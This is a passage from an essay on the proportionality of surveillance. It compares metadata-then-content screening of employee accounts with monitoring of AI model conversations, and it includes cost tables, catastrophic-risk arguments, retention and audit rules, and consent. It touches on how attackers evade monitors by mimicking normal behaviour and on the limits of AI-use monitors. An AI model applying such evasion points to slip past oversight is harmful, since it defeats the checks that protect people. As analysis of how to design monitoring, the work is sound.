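compromised accounts. Opening everyone's content would find 1.8 more but expose about 9,490 more people, so each extra case would cost about 5,270 opened records.

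An overseer can't use the necessity step to choose between these designs, because the less intrusive one doesn't work quite as well (7.2 compared with 9), so the choice depends on balancing detection against profiling.

The two-stage design should also lead to fewer false accusations. If content review wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts, opening every account produces about 100 false accusations, compared with about 5 in the two-stage design.

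All these figures assume that the two stages make their mistakes independently. Dropping that assumption changes the number of cases found only slightly. With the same detection rates for each stage, the two-stage design could find as few as 7 compromised accounts if the attackers that the metadata stage misses are all easy to recognise from content, or 8 if a skilled attacker who evades one stage tends to evade the other. Finding an extra case would then require opening between about 4,750 and 9,490 records.

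The number of false accusations depends much more on whether the two stages make their mistakes independently. The archivist's unusual work might look suspicious in both metadata and content. If everyone whom content review would wrongly flag is also among the 500 harmless people flagged in the first stage, the two-stage design produces as many false accusations as opening everything.

Scanning metadata is intrusive too, and it affects all 10,000 employees. According to ACA-Europe, the Czech Supreme Court confirmed in December 2025 that the state must apologise to a citizen for a law on storing nearly everyone's communications metadata. The judges noted that such data allow specific conclusions about people's private lives. That case concerned a national law, but the firm's metadata could support similar conclusions.

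Suppose that scanning one person's metadata is a tenth as intrusive as opening their content. Scanning 10,000 people is then as intrusive as opening the content of 1,000, and makes up about two-thirds of the intrusion in the two-stage design. The firm would then protect its employees more by halving the metadata it collects than by halving the number of people it reviews.

### How severity changes the answer

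Let H be the harm from missing one compromised account, and c the harm from opening one person's content, measured in the same units. Leaving metadata aside, the two-stage design is better than reading nobody's content if

7.2H > 508c

which means that H has to be more than about 70 times c. Opening everyone's content is better than the two-stage design if

1.8H > 9,492c

or if H is more than about 5,270 times c.

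If the firm values c at €50, it should read nobody's content when a missed account costs less than about €3,500, use the two-stage design when it costs between €3,500 and about €264,000, and open everything when it costs more. The €50 is invented, and employees might put the figure much higher. But the middle range is so wide that the firm's figure could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision about many thefts.

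The firm also has options between flagging 5% of harmless accounts and opening everything, because it can lower the threshold of the first stage. If the metadata scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier calculations, it gets these results:

| Harmless accounts flagged by metadata | Compromised accounts found | People whose content the firm opens | Extra records opened per extra case, compared with the row above |
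|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.07 | 106 | 21 (compared with reading nothing) |
| 5% | 7.20 | 508 | 190 |
| 10% | 7.97 | 1,008 | 650 |
| 20% | 8.55 | 2,008 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 8.94 | 5,005 | 7,600 |
| All | 9.00 | 10,000 | 86,000 |

The firm should keep lowering the threshold until the harm of opening more people's content outweighs the benefit of finding another compromised account. If missing a compromised account is as bad as opening 1,000 people's content, the firm should stop at 10%. If it is as bad as opening 10,000 people's content, the firm should stop at 50%, although a comparison of only two designs would have favoured opening everything. Going from 50% to everyone exposes another 5,000 people each round and finds one more compromised account about every 17 rounds.

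The two-stage design would do worse than these figures suggest if some attackers left no trace in the metadata. At any reasonable threshold, the first stage will miss a thief who copies the accountant's habits perfectly. The firm can find out how common this is by staging attacks or by opening the content of a small random sample of unflagged accounts.

### When a missed attack could be catastrophic

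If H is large enough, opening everything always comes out ahead in the calculation. Suppose the overseer is an AI company, and every malicious user it misses has a one-in-1,000 chance of using its model to start a pandemic that kills a million people. Each miss then causes 1,000 deaths on average, and few people would consider 86,000 opened conversations worse than that. Someone who accepts these numbers could argue that weighing privacy makes sense when the harm is payroll theft but not when it is mass death.

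However, the answer depends almost entirely on the one-in-1,000 chance. If it were one in a billion, the average loss would be 0.001 lives. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so an overseer who is free to choose it can justify any amount of surveillance.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights faced a much smaller version of this problem. A Romanian court had defended the monitoring by citing possible damage to the company's computers and liability for illegal activity online. The Grand Chamber called these dangers theoretical, because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to them. An AI company can't wait for proof that a particular user is starting a pandemic, but it can test whether a model would give real help to someone who tried, and reserve the closest monitoring for models that would.

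Anthropic's 30-day rule has a similar limit, since it covers only the company's most capable models. The company also waived the rule for eligible organisations in September, which would have been unreasonable if it believed that any chance of catastrophe outweighed every customer's privacy.

A more dangerous attack doesn't make the monitor more accurate, either. If analysts have time to read only 508 people's content, they find an average of 7.2 compromised accounts when they use metadata to choose the people and about 0.46 when they choose at random. Software can read everyone's content, but people still have to check what it flags.

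A monitor that misses one attacker in ten is also a poor defence against a harm that must never happen. The more serious the harm, the stronger the case for removing the ability to cause it, for example by giving a model only to approved partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Reading everyone's conversations creates its own extreme risk, because whoever controls the system could turn it against journalists or political opponents. Chan and colleagues discuss concentration of power as a possible consequence of making AI agents more visible to overseers. Anyone who counts the unlikely disasters that monitoring could prevent should also count those it could cause.

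These replies don't completely answer the objection. If tests show that a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, having software check every request for that kind of help seems justified, even though nearly all users are innocent. But the argument doesn't justify letting staff browse conversations or searching them for lesser offences.

### An order of questions

An overseer can avoid much of this weighing by asking first the questions that could make the others unnecessary:

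1. Can permissions remove the risk? If an agent can't send files outside the firm, nobody has to monitor what it sends.
2. Will group data do? If a department's average reveals the attack, the firm doesn't need anyone's personal history.
3. Is a pseudonym enough? An analyst can examine the activity of account 4,817 and look up the name only when somebody has to contact its owner.
4. Must anyone read content? The firm should first check the action and its destination, then the user's instruction.
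5. Who reads it? Software can go first, followed by the employee concerned, and then an analyst who has no say over that employee's pay.
6. For how long does the firm keep it?
7. Who audits all this?

Some people would stop after the first question and have firms restrict agents instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen consider this objection and reply that restrictions alone work only if somebody can predict how an agent will fail. That is a good reason to go on to the second question, but not to skip to the fourth.

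The firm can answer the sixth question by looking at how long its past attacks went unnoticed. Suppose that each week it discovers half of the thefts that it hasn't yet noticed. Records that go back four weeks would then cover the whole of

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

of thefts by the time it discovers them, and eight weeks would cover 99.6%. Doubling the period would double the stored records but help with only about one theft in 17. If the firm's worst thefts tend to be the slowest ones, it might still want the longer period for a few important records, such as payments and files sent outside.

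Different records can also have different time limits. The CNIL's preference for weekly summaries would suit the firm's baselines, which don't need a record of each file opening once the software has counted it. The firm has to keep the text of a flagged message until somebody has resolved the case and the employee has had a chance to appeal.

The CNIL found that several people at Amazon shared one account, with a weak password, for the software that controlled its warehouse cameras, which made it harder to trace who had looked at the images. At the firm, each analyst needs a separate login so that audits can trace who looked at what, and somebody outside the security team should regularly check a sample of the accounts that analysts opened.

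The auditor should also check whether the monitoring still works. If the firm opens 508 people's content in each round and finds two real compromises where it expected seven, either attacks have become rarer or the monitor has got worse. Either way, the original justification no longer holds, and the auditor should be able to suspend the content reviews until the firm has a new one.

### Consent and power

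Employees' consent is unlikely to justify the monitoring, because under the GDPR consent counts only if people give it freely, and somebody who fears losing their job can't easily refuse. The Grand Chamber's criteria still require an employer to warn people, but a warning doesn't make unlimited monitoring lawful.

Individual consent also works poorly for security monitoring. If 500 employees opt out, an attacker who learns their names can target 500 unmonitored accounts. Bystanders, such as the supplier who mentions surgery in an email, have no chance to consent.

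Employees can negotiate as a group, however. A union or works council could bargain over what the firm records, who may read it and which uses are forbidden. The AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows countries to keep laws that protect workers better than the Act does, and to encourage collective agreements that do so.

Bargaining matters because the firm bears most of the loss from a missed theft, while employees bear most of the harm from an opened mailbox. If the firm alone chooses the value of c, it will probably choose one that is too low. It could let employees' representatives set the value, or it could pay that amount to each harmless person whose content an analyst opens. At €50 a person, the two-stage design would cost about €25,000 a round and opening everything about €500,000. The security team would then have a reason to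 open fewer accounts, and every employee who received a payment would know that someone had looked at their content.

The people with the least power may be the last to hear about monitoring. The CNIL found that until April 2020 Amazon hadn't made sure its temporary warehouse workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. Contractors and interns could easily be in the same position if a firm announces monitoring only on a staff website they can't open.

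Chatbot users can leave more easily than employees can resign, but they rarely have a representative who can negotiate with the AI company. Large business customers can win better terms, as the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule showed. An independent auditor or a regulator would have to represent everyone else.

Courts offer little help once the harm is done. Bărbulescu won ten years after losing his job, and the European Court of Human Rights awarded him no money for the distress, ruling that the judgment was sufficient. In December 2025 Denmark's Supreme Court rejected claims over a stolen laptop that held data on about 20,000 residents of one municipality. According to ACA-Europe, the residents who sued couldn't prove that they had suffered harm or that anyone had looked at the data. An employee whose profile leaks from the firm could face the same difficulty, since people seldom find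 out who has read a stolen file.
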